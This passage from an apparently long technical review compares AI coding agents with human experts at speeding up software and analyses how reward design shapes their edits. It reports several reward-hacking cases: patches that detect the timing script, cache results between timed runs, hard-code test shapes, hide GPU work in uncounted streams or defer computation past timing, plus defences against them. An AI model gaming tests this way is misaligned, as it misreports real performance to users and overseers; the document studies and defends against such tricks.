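Ma and colleagues also found that agents' patches tended to add a cache, an early exit or a fast path (a quicker route through the code for certain inputs). Experts more often sped up the general route by keeping data in compact arrays, replacing Python operations with operations on whole arrays, or moving loops into compiled code.

One pandas task involves comparisons on a column with missing entries. The original code converted the result to an array of separate Python objects, which is slow. The expert kept the data in compact form by filling each gap with "false" and recording its position in a second array, which made the script 20.5× faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a fast path for columns with no missing entries. For all other columns, it kept the conversion to Python objects but shortened the steps that followed. Its changes made the script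 2.3× faster.

On a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, Claude 3.7 Sonnet achieved a larger speedup than the expert. A function that rotates a shape built a small matrix from the angle and multiplied it with another in NumPy, which has a large overhead for matrices of only nine numbers. The expert wrote out the arithmetic one number at a time, for a 1.9× speedup. Claude kept NumPy and stored the last rotation matrix to reuse if the next call had the same angle, for a 2.4× speedup.

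The cache beat the expert's edit on the benchmark, but whether it would do so for a user depends on how often angles repeat. If every rotation in the script repeated the previous angle, the cache saves 58% of the running time on a repeated angle and nothing on a new one. The expert's edit saves 47% at any angle, so the cache is better only if more than about 80% of a user's rotations repeat the previous angle.

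Some of the agents' speedups didn't depend on a quirk of the test script. For example, in a pandas function that turns a column into a dictionary, the expert removed an unnecessary step for each entry and gained 1.38×. GPT-5 mini converted the whole column to a Python list in one compiled operation and gained 1.98×. Ma and colleagues object to how GPT-5 mini's code is written, since it looks up an internal attribute and has a fallback in case the conversion fails.

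By the definitions used here, all six of these edits are constant-factor gains. The expert's 20.5× speedup in pandas comes from handling each entry faster, and both versions still handle every entry once. Ma and colleagues describe expert work as restructuring that reduces the work per element. So their contrast between agents and experts is mainly about how widely a gain applies, and much less about whether it is algorithmic or constant-factor. A cache doesn't fit either category neatly, because its speedup rises with the number of repeated calls and may not change with the size of the input.

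Agents sometimes find algorithmic gains in libraries. In a GSO task on Pillow, an image library, o4-mini rewrote the code that counts the frames in a TIFF file so that it follows the pointers from one frame's record to the next without loading the frames. Shetty and colleagues describe this as a reduction from O(n²) to O(n). The measured speedup was about 4.2×, far less than the pandas expert's speedup from a constant-factor change.

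#### Patches that fit only the test script

Some agents went further than a narrow cache. Ma and colleagues saw patches that hard-coded the test script's array shapes or data types. One patch made a pandas function return a table unchanged when it should have applied a calculation to each group of rows. Another replaced NumPy's `arange` function for the whole program, which broke unrelated code.

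While building the benchmark, Ma and colleagues also found patches that used two tricks described earlier, detecting the timing script and caching results between timing runs. The final harness rejects new code that inspects its callers. It also starts a fresh process for every repetition, which clears stored results. Some caching can still get through because one repetition may call the workload several times. They print a pandas script that calls it five times and a NumPy script that calls it 100 times.

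Experts write input-specific code too. Ma and colleagues cite a NumPy change that speeds up operations on small arrays but adds overhead on large ones. A pandas change slightly slowed operations on short tables to fix a slowdown on long ones. The maintainers merged both because they knew which sizes mattered to users. The benchmark therefore lets agents tune code to the size or type of the input and forbids only code that detects the timing script.

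#### Where agents look and when they stop

Ma and colleagues timed each function before and after every patch to find which functions the expert's time savings came from. Across five combinations of model and agent framework, an average of about 71% of those savings came from functions that the agent had not noticeably improved. About 42% came from files where the agent had made no notable gain, and 30% from other functions in files where it had. Ma and Reddi (2026), in *SWE-fficiency*, a blog post about the benchmark, describe this as choosing the wrong file or function about 71% of the time.

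That wording is slightly too strong, because the 71% is a share of the time saved, not a count of mistakes, and an agent can find a good speedup in a function that the expert left alone. The analysis also covers only 2025 models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini, not Claude Opus 4.5. Still, the agents did worst on long-running scripts and on tasks where the expert achieved a large speedup, while the length of the expert's patch made little difference. This fits the view that finding the right place to edit is harder than writing the edit.

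Agents that achieved smaller speedups than the expert had typically stopped after 30 to 50 actions, although the limit was 100. Ma and colleagues call this satisficing, meaning that the agent stops at the first measurable speedup. The instructions may have encouraged it. They told the agent to make sure that the workload got faster and to finish once it was satisfied, but set no target such as the expert's speedup, so an agent that stopped after a 1.2× gain had followed them.

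### Java projects and SWE-Opt

Java programs show a similar pattern. In *Do AI Models Dream of Faster Code?*, Yi, Gay and Leitner (2025) screened more than 3,000 changes in 30 open-source projects and kept 65 tasks from four of them, including the messaging system Kafka and the database engine Presto. They timed every version with benchmarks the projects' developers had written. The expert speedups ranged from 1.05× to more than 145,000×.

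Yi and colleagues tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models, with three attempts for every combination of task, model and prompt. The models were not full agents. They received the relevant source files and, in some versions of the prompt, the benchmark code or a description of the problem. They could repair a patch that failed to compile or broke a test, but they could not measure running time.

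For most tasks, the models produced a patch that compiled and passed the tests, and the patches often made the code much faster. But human developers did clearly better in three of the four projects. Results across tasks ranged from slowdowns to speedups that beat the developer's. Describing the problem in the prompt helped more than anything else, which suggests that the models had trouble finding the slow code on their own. They often missed the best solution even with the description.

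The models' patches changed less of the code than the developers' patches but added more branches. Yi and colleagues measured branching with cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through a piece of code. A fast path adds a route, so the Java result fits what Ma and colleagues saw in Python, although the extra branches could have other causes.

*SWE-Opt* (Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues, June 2026) reports much weaker results. Its 102 tasks come from expert patches to pandas, scikit-learn and xarray, three Python libraries for data analysis. It times each function on a range of inputs, typically six combinations of settings, and repeats the measurements in fresh containers until the average is stable. A change counts only if it is clearly larger than the timing noise. The agents had 50 steps, could run commands and got a description of the target function, but could not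 see the performance tests.

| Model | Passed the correctness tests | Detectable change in running time | Average speedup where detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 1.18× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.3% | 14.7% | 25.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 94.1% | 17.6% | 1.29× |
| Human experts | | 93.1% | 15.48× |

More than two thirds of each agent's patches were correct but made no measurable difference to speed. Sarıkayak and colleagues conclude that working as an agent made patches correct more often but not faster. Their results for GPT-5.2, however, show some improvement in speed too. When it had to write a patch in one go, even with the right files in the prompt, only 3.9% of its patches had a detectable effect, and those slowed the code on average (0.69×). As an agent, it had a detectable effect on 14.7% of tasks, with a small average speedup.

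Claude Sonnet 4.6's average of 25.29× covers only 15 tasks, and Sarıkayak and colleagues attribute it to a few cases. In the one-shot tests, the model had one striking success, on a sliding-window operation. The speedup rose with input size to around 100×, while the peak-memory reduction stayed near 16×. The rising speedup could reflect an algorithmic gain, or a constant-factor gain that fixed overhead partly hid on small inputs.

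GPT-5.2 was tested on both Python benchmarks, which allows a rough comparison. It sped up 86% of the scripts in SWE-fficiency but had a detectable effect on only 14.7% of the tasks in SWE-Opt. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since without a noise threshold an unchanged program will look slightly faster about half the time. Noise can't explain the 52% of scripts on which GPT-5.2 beat an expert's speedup. A more likely reason is that SWE-fficiency gives the agent the slow script, which it can time after every edit, while an agent in SWE-Opt has to write its own. SWE-fficiency also allowed twice as many actions.

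### Three scientific programs

Poličar and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, three computations from data analysis and biology. They set the scope, defined what counted as a correct result and supplied a way to check it. The agent then worked without help, sometimes for several hours.

| Computation | Compared with | Speedup | Main source of the gain | Slower growth of the work? |
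|---|---|---|---|---|
| t-SNE on 500,000 points | openTSNE | 4.4–7.7× | 34 separate edits | No |
| Gene-set scoring | GSEApy | 136× | A known formula, used efficiently | Yes |
| Graphlet counting | Orca | about 160× | A new algorithm | Yes |

**t-SNE** draws data with many variables as a two-dimensional map, with similar items close together. An exact calculation compares every pair of points, so programs use approximations. openTSNE offers Barnes–Hut, which needs about N log N steps for N points, and FIt-SNE, which needs about N. The agent worked on the phase that moves the points into place, which normally takes 80–90% of the running time. It ran the project's 174 tests after each change and kept only changes that made the program faster.

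Overnight, the agent tried about 60 ideas and kept 34. On one thread, Barnes–Hut's running time fell from 62 minutes to 8, and FIt-SNE's fell from 9 minutes to 2. Most of the edits were the kinds described earlier for compilers and memory, such as better data layout, specialized code and more parallel work. The agent also simplified the mathematics of one stage of FIt-SNE, cutting that stage's time by about a quarter. None of the changes altered how the work grows with N.

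If all 34 edits had contributed in every configuration, each would have gained about 5% on average. Together they made the optimized phase several times faster, even though the developers had already tuned the program. The speedup for the whole program is smaller. By Amdahl's law, if a phase takes 80–90% of the running time and becomes 4.4–7.7× faster, the whole program becomes roughly 2.6× to 4.6× faster.

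**Gene-set scoring.** Single-sample gene set enrichment analysis ranks a sample's genes by activity and measures whether a given set, such as the genes in one biological pathway, sits near the top. The score sums, over every position in the ranking, the difference between two running totals, one for genes in the set and one for the rest. GSEApy, the fastest existing program, scans the whole ranking for every pair of sample and gene set.

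The pass is unnecessary because a gene at position p in a ranking of N genes counts towards its running total at every position from p to the end, which is N − p + 1 times. Multiplying the gene's contribution by that number replaces the repeated additions, and subtraction then gives the total for genes outside the set. With 20,000 ranked genes and a set of 100, the program needs about 100 steps per score instead of 20,000.

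Another program, GSVA, already used a formula of this kind but, according to Poličar and colleagues, did not run as fast as the formula allows. The agent rewrote the calculation as a multiplication by a sparse matrix, which is mostly zeros and stores only the nonzero entries. Scoring 2,000 gene sets in 1,000 samples took 2.2 seconds, compared with 5 minutes in GSEApy. This is an algorithmic gain because the advantage grows with the number of ranked genes if the sets stay the same size. The idea came from people, though, and the agent contributed an implementation that achieved the speedup.

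Poličar and colleagues also note that the advantage widened as they added gene sets. That alone wouldn't show that running time grows more slowly, because a fixed amount of work, such as ranking each sample's genes once, could produce the same pattern.

A graphlet is a small connected pattern inside a network, such as a triangle or a chain of four nodes. Researchers describe a node by how often it occupies each position in each pattern. Listing every occurrence of patterns with up to five nodes takes on the order of n·d⁴ steps, where n is the number of nodes in the network and d is the largest number of connections any node has. Hočevar and a colleague developed Orca, which calculates the counts for larger patterns from those for smaller ones and takes about n·d³ steps in expectation.

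The agent's program had to produce exactly the same counts as Orca and a full listing, and the agent used a different algorithm to do it. On a network of human proteins with about 22,000 nodes and 340,000 connections, the new program took 13 seconds and Orca took 35 minutes. On random networks with 10,000 nodes, Orca's running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of connections and the new program's with the square, so the speedup roughly doubles when the number of connections doubles. This is the clearest algorithmic gain by an agent in the studies covered here.

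The team included the original developers of openTSNE and Orca, who knew the programs well enough to spot a wrong result and had little reason to pick weak versions of their own software as baselines. But they also knew which computations had answers that a program could check, and they chose all three themselves. They report no failed attempts, and they timed everything on one laptop. Three successes show that such gains are possible, but not how often an agent would achieve them on software that someone else picked. Poličar and colleagues limit their claim to well-defined problems with checkable results.

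### Why the results differ

The newest model, Claude Opus 5, did best, so the simplest explanation is that models improved. The AlgoTune, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Opt scores above all come from other models. Agents' scores on GSO rose steeply in the year before Claude Opus 5 appeared, and in PERFOPT-Bench, GPT-5.5 sped up an equation solver that Kimi K2.6 could not. But the setup also matters a great deal, because GPT-5.2 tops the AlgoTune leaderboard and beats the human expert on half the tasks in SWE-fficiency, yet seldom makes a measurable difference in SWE-Opt.

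The effect of the time allowed is harder to separate from the effect of the model. In the t-SNE run, the agent tried 60 ideas. If each took at least two actions, one to edit and one to test, the run needed at least 120 actions, more than SWE-fficiency allows. But most of the weaker attempts in SWE-fficiency ended long before the limit, so a larger allowance alone would probably not have helped those models. They would also have needed some way of being kept at the task, as when the Ljubljana team had its agent keep improving the program and test every change.

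Mature code leaves less to gain, which may explain part of AlgoTune's low scores, since its reference libraries are among the most heavily used numerical software, but it doesn't explain the other results well. Every task in SWE-fficiency and SWE-Opt contains an inefficiency that a developer later removed, and agents still missed many of them, while openTSNE was already highly tuned and gained 4.4× or more. The two largest Ljubljana gains were possible because a better method existed than the best one known. GSEApy, for example, is a fast program that uses a slow method, and tuning its inner loop would not have changed how many genes it visits.

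Task selection probably matters most for the comparison with experts. The benchmarks consist of changes that a developer had already made and merged, so the expert succeeds on nearly every task by construction. Nobody recorded the functions that experts tried and failed to speed up. The case studies have the opposite bias, since the people who chose the problems also decided which results to publish. A benchmark of randomly chosen functions, with equal time for agents and developers, would remove both biases.

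The agents' jobs also differed. In the Ljubljana study, people had already chosen which slow computation to improve, and in two of the three cases the agent could write a new program from scratch. In SWE-fficiency, the agent had to find the slow function in a large library and change it without breaking thousands of tests. The Java models did better when the prompt described the problem, which is further evidence that much of the difficulty lies in finding what to optimize. Running Claude Opus 5 on SWE-fficiency's tasks, once with only the slow script and once with the prompt also naming the function the expert changed, would show how much of the gap to the experts comes from finding the function and how much from editing it.

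## Why a speedup reward can favour small edits

Models may make small edits partly because reinforcement learning makes them more likely to repeat the kinds of edit that scored well. A small edit usually works but gives a small speedup, while a new algorithm often fails but gives a large speedup when it works. Which becomes more common depends on how the reward function scores failures and very large speedups.

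Suppose a model can speed up a program with either a small edit or a new algorithm. The small edit is correct 95% of the time and gives a 1.5× speedup. The new algorithm is correct 30% of the time and gives a 6× speedup. The table shows the average reward for each under seven scoring rules.

| Reward | Small edit | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup, with failures counted as 1.0 | 1.475 | 2.5 |
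| Speedup, with failures counted as 0 | 1.425 | 1.8 |
| Speedup capped at 1.5×, with failures counted as 1.0 | 1.475 | 1.15 |
| Logarithm of the speedup, with −1 for a failure | 0.34 | −0.16 |
| 1 for any correct program, otherwise 0 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| 1 for a correct program faster than 2×, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Best of eight attempts, with failures counted as 1.0 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

The new algorithm earns the higher average reward under plain speedup because its rare successes are so large. Researchers often avoid plain speedup as a reward because a few huge values can dominate training. *Pearl* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning to choose a sequence of code transformations, uses the logarithm of the speedup instead. Logarithms add up over successive transformations, and they also shrink extreme values. In the example, with natural logarithms, any penalty above about 0.23 for a failed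 attempt makes the small edit the better choice.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) uses all three devices to reward programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors. The reward takes the logarithm of the speedup, stops rising at 16×, and subtracts a penalty for programs that fail to compile or give wrong outputs. A 16× cap would not affect a 6× speedup. In the example, if failures count as 1.0, the small edit overtakes the new algorithm only when the cap is below about 2.6×.

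The probabilities also change during training. If small edits earn more reward at first, the model attempts new algorithms less often and gets less practice at making them work. A model that could have learned to write the new algorithm correctly 60% of the time may never reach that rate.

### What happens inside a group of attempts

Many of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that attempt.

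Normalizing the rewards can erase the difference between a small gain and a large one. Suppose seven of eight attempts give a 1.5× speedup and the eighth gives 6×. The eighth gets a normalized reward of about 2.6. It would get about the same reward for a 1.6× speedup, because the standard deviation shrinks along with the gap. The same happens if all eight programs are equally fast and one has a lucky timing.

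Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore timed programs carefully in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a model to speed up GPU programs from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks written in the machine-learning library PyTorch. Each candidate ran for 30 minutes on its own GPU, in random order with the original. They discarded candidates whose timings varied too much, rounded speedups towards 1, and repeated any measurement above 3× on a second GPU.

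Careful timing didn't remove the incentive to cheat. In an early run, 82 of the 250 programs opened extra streams, which are queues of work for the graphics processor. The harness timed only the main stream, so it missed the work in the others and reported an overall speedup of 18×. Other programs shrank the task or returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after timing had ended.

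### CUDA-L1's cap and checking model

Li and colleagues fixed the loopholes they found and added two general defences. When a program's reward jumps sharply, a second model examines the program alongside the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known cheats. They also limit the reward any single program can receive by subtracting the mean reward, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping the result at 1.5.

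They justify the 1.5 by arguing that a 1.5× speedup over PyTorch is already significant, but the formula caps the speedup at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, not at 1.5×. If rewards average 1.4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, the cap is 2.0×, and a 6× program earns no more than a 2× one. With a standard deviation of 2, the cap is 4.4×. In the example at the start, the first cap would favour the small edit and the second would favour the new algorithm.

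Both defences mostly affect large speedups. That makes sense for catching cheats, but real algorithmic gains also appear as sudden jumps. If the checking model wrongly rejects honest programs, they will mostly be those with the largest gains, while a 1.1× edit passes unexamined. HackDetector, the judge built for GSO, also relies on a model's judgement, but its mistakes affect only a score, whereas mistakes during training change what the model learns.

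The trained model still found some algorithmic gains. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. The original program builds the full N × N matrix and does about N²M multiplications. The model's version multiplies each row by a single number, which takes N·M multiplications, and ran 64× faster. Such cases seem to have been the exception. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the ten most frequent techniques from the optimized programs. All ten concern memory use, combining operations or organizing parallel work, which normally give constant-factor gains. The median speedup was 1.42× and the mean 3.12×.

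### Kevin and the costly operator

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 180 KernelBench tasks. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speedup, and an incorrect one scored 0. The size of the bonus for correctness can change which kind of edit earns more. In the example, a bonus of 0.3 gives the small edit an average score of 1.71 and the new algorithm 1.89. A bonus of 1 raises these to 2.38 and 2.10, so the small edit scores higher.

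Baronio and colleagues saw something similar in training. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on producing correct programs and explored speedups less. With no bonus, the reward stopped improving. Even with a bonus of 0.3, a model trained on single attempts stayed with safe programs instead of trying riskier ways to make them faster.

The clearest case of a small edit succeeding came from tasks that chain several operations. A typical task applies a convolution, which needs a lot of computation, followed by steps that need little, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The model merged the steps that needed little computation into one routine and left the convolution to PyTorch.

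Under the scoring rule, a small edit can score higher on average than a new algorithm because it is more likely to be correct. Suppose the convolution takes 90% of the running time. By Amdahl's law, removing all the other steps would give a speedup of at most 1.11×. A merged version that gives 1.1× and is correct 95% of the time scores 0.95 × 1.4 = 1.33 on average. A new convolution that makes the program 1.8× faster but is correct half the time scores 0.5 × 2.1 = 1.05.

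Baronio and colleagues treated the use of PyTorch's own operations as reward hacking and gave 0 to any answer that used them. This rule forces the model to write the convolution itself, but it also rules out a reasonable solution, since PyTorch's convolution may already be the fastest available.

They also changed how training assigned credit. The model got four turns at each task and saw the compiler's errors or the measured speedup after each one. A turn's reward was its own score, plus 0.4 times the next turn's, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on, so a failed attempt could still receive some reward if it led to a better program. One test case shows why this might help. The model's first version ran 1.06× as fast as PyTorch, the second did not compile, and the third, with a new loop order, ran at only 0.61×. A different loop order then gave 1.19×, and the seventh version reached 1.93×.

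On 100 new tasks, with 16 sequences of eight turns, the model trained this way reached an average best speedup of 1.10×, against 0.85× for the model trained on single attempts. Both produced a correct program for 82% of the tasks, so the extra speed didn't come from solving more of them. But the 1.93× program got its last big gain from loop unrolling, so better credit for risky attempts does not necessarily lead to better algorithms.

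### Measuring progress towards an expert

Jing and colleagues raise three objections to using plain speedup as a reward. Running time means nothing until a program is correct. The scale of speedups differs between tasks, because some programs have far more room to improve than others. And if every attempt in a group fails, all of them get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them.

RLPF scores failed answers by how far they got, from −0.05 for an answer without a usable program to 0.10 for a program that runs but gives wrong output. A correct program earns the share of the gap between the baseline and the expert's version that it closes, plus 0.16 for beating the baseline and another 0.10 for matching the expert. It never earns less than 0.15.

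They trained Qwen3-32B with this reward and with two simpler ones, and tested each version on 306 tasks.

| Training reward | Correct | Faster than baseline | Matches expert | Average share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.1% | 8.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| Correctness only | 50.0% | 31.7% | 16.3% | 29.0% |
| Running time only | 37.9% | 31.7% | 17.6% | 24.7% |
| RLPF | 54.6% | 46.4% | 25.8% | 38.6% |

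Rewarding running time alone did worse overall than rewarding correctness alone. It produced fewer correct programs, though a larger share of them were faster than the baseline. Chambon and colleagues also found that adding average running time to a correctness reward raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by only 0.6 percentage points, on a test that counts speed as well as correctness.

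RLPF's reward can still favour small edits. If the expert's version in the example is 6× faster, the 1.5× edit saves a third of the running time, which is 40% of the expert's saving. Assuming that failed programs run but give wrong output, the average reward with bonuses is 0.54 for the small edit and 0.45 for the new algorithm. Without the 0.16 bonus for beating the baseline, the new algorithm's average would be slightly higher, at 0.40 against 0.39.

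For example, in one family of 19 test tasks that involve looking up values in sorted intervals, the trained model solved every task and beat the baseline on 18, but closed only about 1% of the gap on average. A program with that average result gets a reward of about 0.17, nearly all of it from the bonus. Jing and colleagues note that removing unnecessary work or improving a loop is often enough to beat a baseline, while matching an expert may take a different algorithm or memory layout.

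Without the bonus, the share of tasks on which the model matched the expert fell from 25.8% to 18.3%. Removing either of the other two parts of the reward lowered the results by almost the same amount, which could mean that all three matter or that the full version had a lucky training run. Jing and colleagues trained each version once and caution that the results don't prove any single part necessary. They also didn't count how many gains under each reward came from new algorithms.

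### All or nothing

A threshold removes the reward for small gains. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses one to evaluate coding agents. In 18 of its 69 tasks, the agent receives a library, such as the video library FFmpeg, without its hand-tuned routines and speeds up one group of functions at a time. Each step earns 1 if the outputs are correct and the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution, and 0 otherwise. The required speedup ranges from 1.2× to 37.6×.

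Most of these thresholds give no reward for a small edit, but they also give none for many substantial improvements. Across nine models, 94.3% of attempted steps gave correct output, with a median speedup of 3.71×. Of the steps that earned nothing, 88.2% were correct but too slow. Giving those steps no reward is acceptable in a test of whether agents can match an expert. In training, however, a model that reached 5× on a step requiring 10× would earn nothing for that progress.

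High thresholds also don't specifically favour algorithmic gains. Many of the missing routines use vector instructions to do the same calculation faster, so an agent can pass a high threshold with a constant-factor gain.

### The correctness gate

Every reward described here depends on the equivalence check, and unsafe edits earn rewards more often when that check is weak. Li and colleagues tested each program on 1,000 random inputs because they found the five used in earlier work insufficient. An edit that gives wrong answers on 1% of inputs has a 95% chance of passing five random tests, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing 1,000.

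More random tests don't catch errors that occur only on inputs the test generator never produces, such as a list too long for a shortened array. A tolerance for rounding errors can also let wrong results pass. Some of Li and colleagues' programs stored an earlier result and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. That result was wrong for the new input, but in a few cases it was close enough to pass.

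Zeng and colleagues require bit-identical output in 16 of the 18 optimization tasks. For floating-point calculations, a rule like this excludes edits that change the order of additions, as `-ffast-math` does. It would also exclude many new algorithms, because a different method usually rounds differently.

Unlike tests, a formal equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs agree on every input. A common approach translates both programs into logical formulas and asks a solver to find an input on which they differ. This works well for short code without loops, such as a multiplication by 7 that becomes a shift and a subtraction. Loops are harder because the number of passes may have no fixed limit. If the new loop closely follows the old one, the checker can compare them step by step, for example by matching each pass of a loop unrolled by four with four passes of the original.

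No such match exists when a program replaces a sort with a running maximum to find the largest number. The checker would have to prove that the last item of a sorted list is its maximum, which requires reasoning about the whole sort. A person can write such a proof, but automatic tools often fail to find one. The tool that Anupam and colleagues used also can't handle many C++ features.

If a reward counts only programs proven correct, a correct algorithm without a proof scores the same as a wrong one. Suppose the checker can prove 90% of the correct small edits in the example and 10% of the correct new algorithms. The average speedup, with failures counted as 1.0, is then 1.43 for the small edit and 1.15 for the new algorithm, which reverses the result in the first row of the table. With the small edit's rate held at 90%, it has the higher average whenever the checker can prove fewer than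 about 28% of the correct new algorithms. A compromise is to accept either a proof or a much larger set of tests, though this would let some wrong programs through.

### Changing what earns a reward

The most direct remedy is the improved baseline described earlier. If the original program already has fast I/O and good compiler settings, a model gets no reward for adding them.

Somebody has to prepare and check a better baseline for every training program. Li and colleagues had Claude 4 add CUDA Graph, an Nvidia feature that reduces the cost of launching GPU work, to the 250 KernelBench programs. It succeeded on 229 of them, with up to ten attempts each. The choice of baseline can also change the measured speedup considerably. On complete neural networks, CUDA-L1's mean speedup was 2.96× over the original programs but only 1.62× over the same programs optimized by PyTorch's compiler with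 its reduce-overhead setting. On single operations, the same compiler setting raised the mean speedup from 2.78× to 3.38×, so compiling a baseline does not always make it faster. A better baseline also removes the incentive for fast I/O, even where a user would benefit from it.

Fresh inputs make stored answers useless, so Zeng and colleagues generate new inputs when they grade an optimization step, and use different ones for checking correctness and for timing. Before they changed the inputs on every timed call, a cache made an encryption function in Google's BoringSSL library appear 194× faster, compared with 38× for the reference solution. This method requires an input generator and a trusted program that supplies correct answers. It does not affect the balance between small edits and new algorithms when both are honest.

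Larger inputs affect the balance between small edits and algorithmic gains. Baronio and colleagues found that many KernelBench inputs were so small that launching the program took up a significant part of the running time, so they enlarged the inputs. Timing at several sizes would show more, but slow programs would take a long time to run at the larger sizes. Chambon and colleagues built separate, larger tests for timing, and only 1,302 of their 2,723 competition problems had enough variation in running time to use for a speed reward.

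A training reward could also pay directly for speedups that grow with the input. If S(n) is the speedup on an input of size n, one measure of growth between sizes n₁ and n₂ is

g = log(S(n₂)/S(n₁)) / log(n₂/n₁)

The value of g is near 0 for a constant-factor gain and near 1 for a change from n² steps to n steps. The first two rows below use the timings from the earlier example of a program with n² steps.

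| Edit | Speedup at 10,000 items | Speedup at 100,000 items | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 5× cheaper | 4.8× | 5.0× | 0.02 |
| n·log₂ n method | 43× | 568× | 1.12 |
| Steps 5× cheaper, plus a one-second pause | 0.83× | 4.8× | 0.76 |

The last row shows a new way to cheat. The pause slows the program at both sizes, but proportionally more on the small input, so the speedup appears to grow with input size. The measure is also sensitive to noise. If each speedup has a random error of 5%, g has an error of about 0.03 when the sizes differ by a factor of ten, and about 0.1 when they differ by a factor of two. Replacing a sort with a single scan gives so little growth that this noise could easily hide it.

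A simpler choice is to reward the speedup at the largest input size the harness can run, measured against an improved baseline. In the table, the new method would earn 568× and the smaller steps 5×, and adding a pause would only lower the reward. But if the reward then takes the logarithm of the speedup, caps it, or penalizes failures heavily, much of that difference disappears.

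## Legitimate optimization or specification gaming

A reward that favours small edits is a problem only if the people who set the task wanted something else. Exploiting such a mismatch is usually called specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm raised that face by flipping the red block over instead of stacking it.

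The definition depends on the designer's intent, so the code alone doesn't show whether an edit is gaming. An unexpected solution can also be a good one. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in a game against Lee Sedol. The move surprised human experts and proved pivotal. They place such moves and the flipped block on one spectrum, and write that there is no objective way to distinguish between them.

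Some of the shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench and GSO, such as made-up answers and deleted features, are easy to classify as specification gaming because the program no longer does its job. Correct edits that make a program faster by a constant factor, such as replacing cin with scanf, are harder to classify.

### The argument that small edits are gaming

The charge against these edits has three premises:

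1. The designer wanted the model to find better algorithms.
2. The reward measures only running time.
3. A constant-factor edit raises the reward without providing a better algorithm.

If all three are true, a model that makes constant-factor edits satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome, which is specification gaming.

Someone who asks for a faster program usually wants it to finish sooner, and a 2× speedup halves the wait whatever its cause. The claim about what the designer wanted is therefore false for many ordinary users. The cause of the speedup matters to them only if the inputs will grow or the program will move to another machine. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Specification gaming* makes the general point that designers don't want to tell an agent how to do a task but do want it done correctly.

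Some benchmarks follow the same principle. Liu and colleagues specify the computation the program must preserve, the workload that must run faster and the files the agent may edit. They let the agent choose the method and explicitly allow changes to compiler options, so an agent that gets a 2× speedup from better build settings has done what they asked.

The PIE study is a less clear case. Shypula and colleagues told the model only to improve the program's performance, but they describe their aim as "high-level" optimization, and their opening example replaces a loop with a formula. However, their abstract counts API changes as high-level optimizations alongside algorithm changes. An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, so replacing cin with scanf is an API change. Shypula and colleagues also present the I/O edits as evidence of the model's skill, and advise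 caution only about the shrunken arrays. The premise that they wanted better algorithms is therefore at most half true.

The charge of specification gaming is stronger when researchers present a benchmark as a measure of algorithmic skill. For instance, it was fair to criticize AlgoTune's results because the speedups came mostly from surface-level changes. Designers who know what they want can also put it in the rules, as Baronio and colleagues did when they gave no reward for programs that used PyTorch's own operations. A model that makes an edit the instructions forbid has broken the literal specification, which is a clearer fault than gaming it.

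The designer may also want to develop better training methods. Krakovna and colleagues note that a loophole may not matter to a researcher who uses a game only to test whether an agent can learn to score. In that case, finding the loophole is a good sign. Cui and colleagues likewise read the shortcuts in PERFOPT-Bench partly as evidence of a strong search for high rewards, although they don't count the resulting speedups.

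The premise that the reward measures only running time is nearly true. The harness also checks correctness, but if it times programs at only one input size, every correct 2× speedup earns the same reward. A harness that times programs at several sizes can reward speedups that grow with input size, so the premise describes a common design, but speedup rewards don't have to work this way.

### When does a useful edit count as gaming?

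A constant-factor edit doesn't improve the algorithm, but it doesn't damage it either, and some definitions of reward hacking require damage. Zhao and colleagues describe reward hacking as optimizing a proxy for the real goal while making the real goal worse, and they credit the formal definition to Skalse and colleagues (2022). *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes the effect of reward hacking in optimization as speedups from programs that don't preserve behaviour. A correct replacement of cin with scanf is not a hack by either description.

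The result can be different for a model's behaviour as a whole. In the earlier example, a small edit usually works and a new algorithm works 30% of the time. A reward based on the logarithm of the speedup, with a penalty for failure, favoured the small edit. If training moves the model from always trying the new algorithm to always making the small edit, its average reward rises from −0.16 to 0.34, but the share of programs that get a better algorithm falls from 30% to zero.

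If the designer wanted better algorithms, the proxy has improved while the real goal has suffered, even though each edit the trained model makes is harmless. A designer who only wanted speed is also worse off, because the mean speedup falls from 2.5× to 1.475× if users keep the original program whenever a rewrite fails. The reward is at fault, and Krakovna and colleagues similarly attribute specification gaming to a badly specified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

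According to Zhao and colleagues, Skalse's group proved that almost no proxy is unhackable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that the result covers every possible policy, including those that choose actions at random. Across that full set, if two reward functions rank policies differently, some change of policy will raise one reward and lower the other, unless one is constant and so useless for training.

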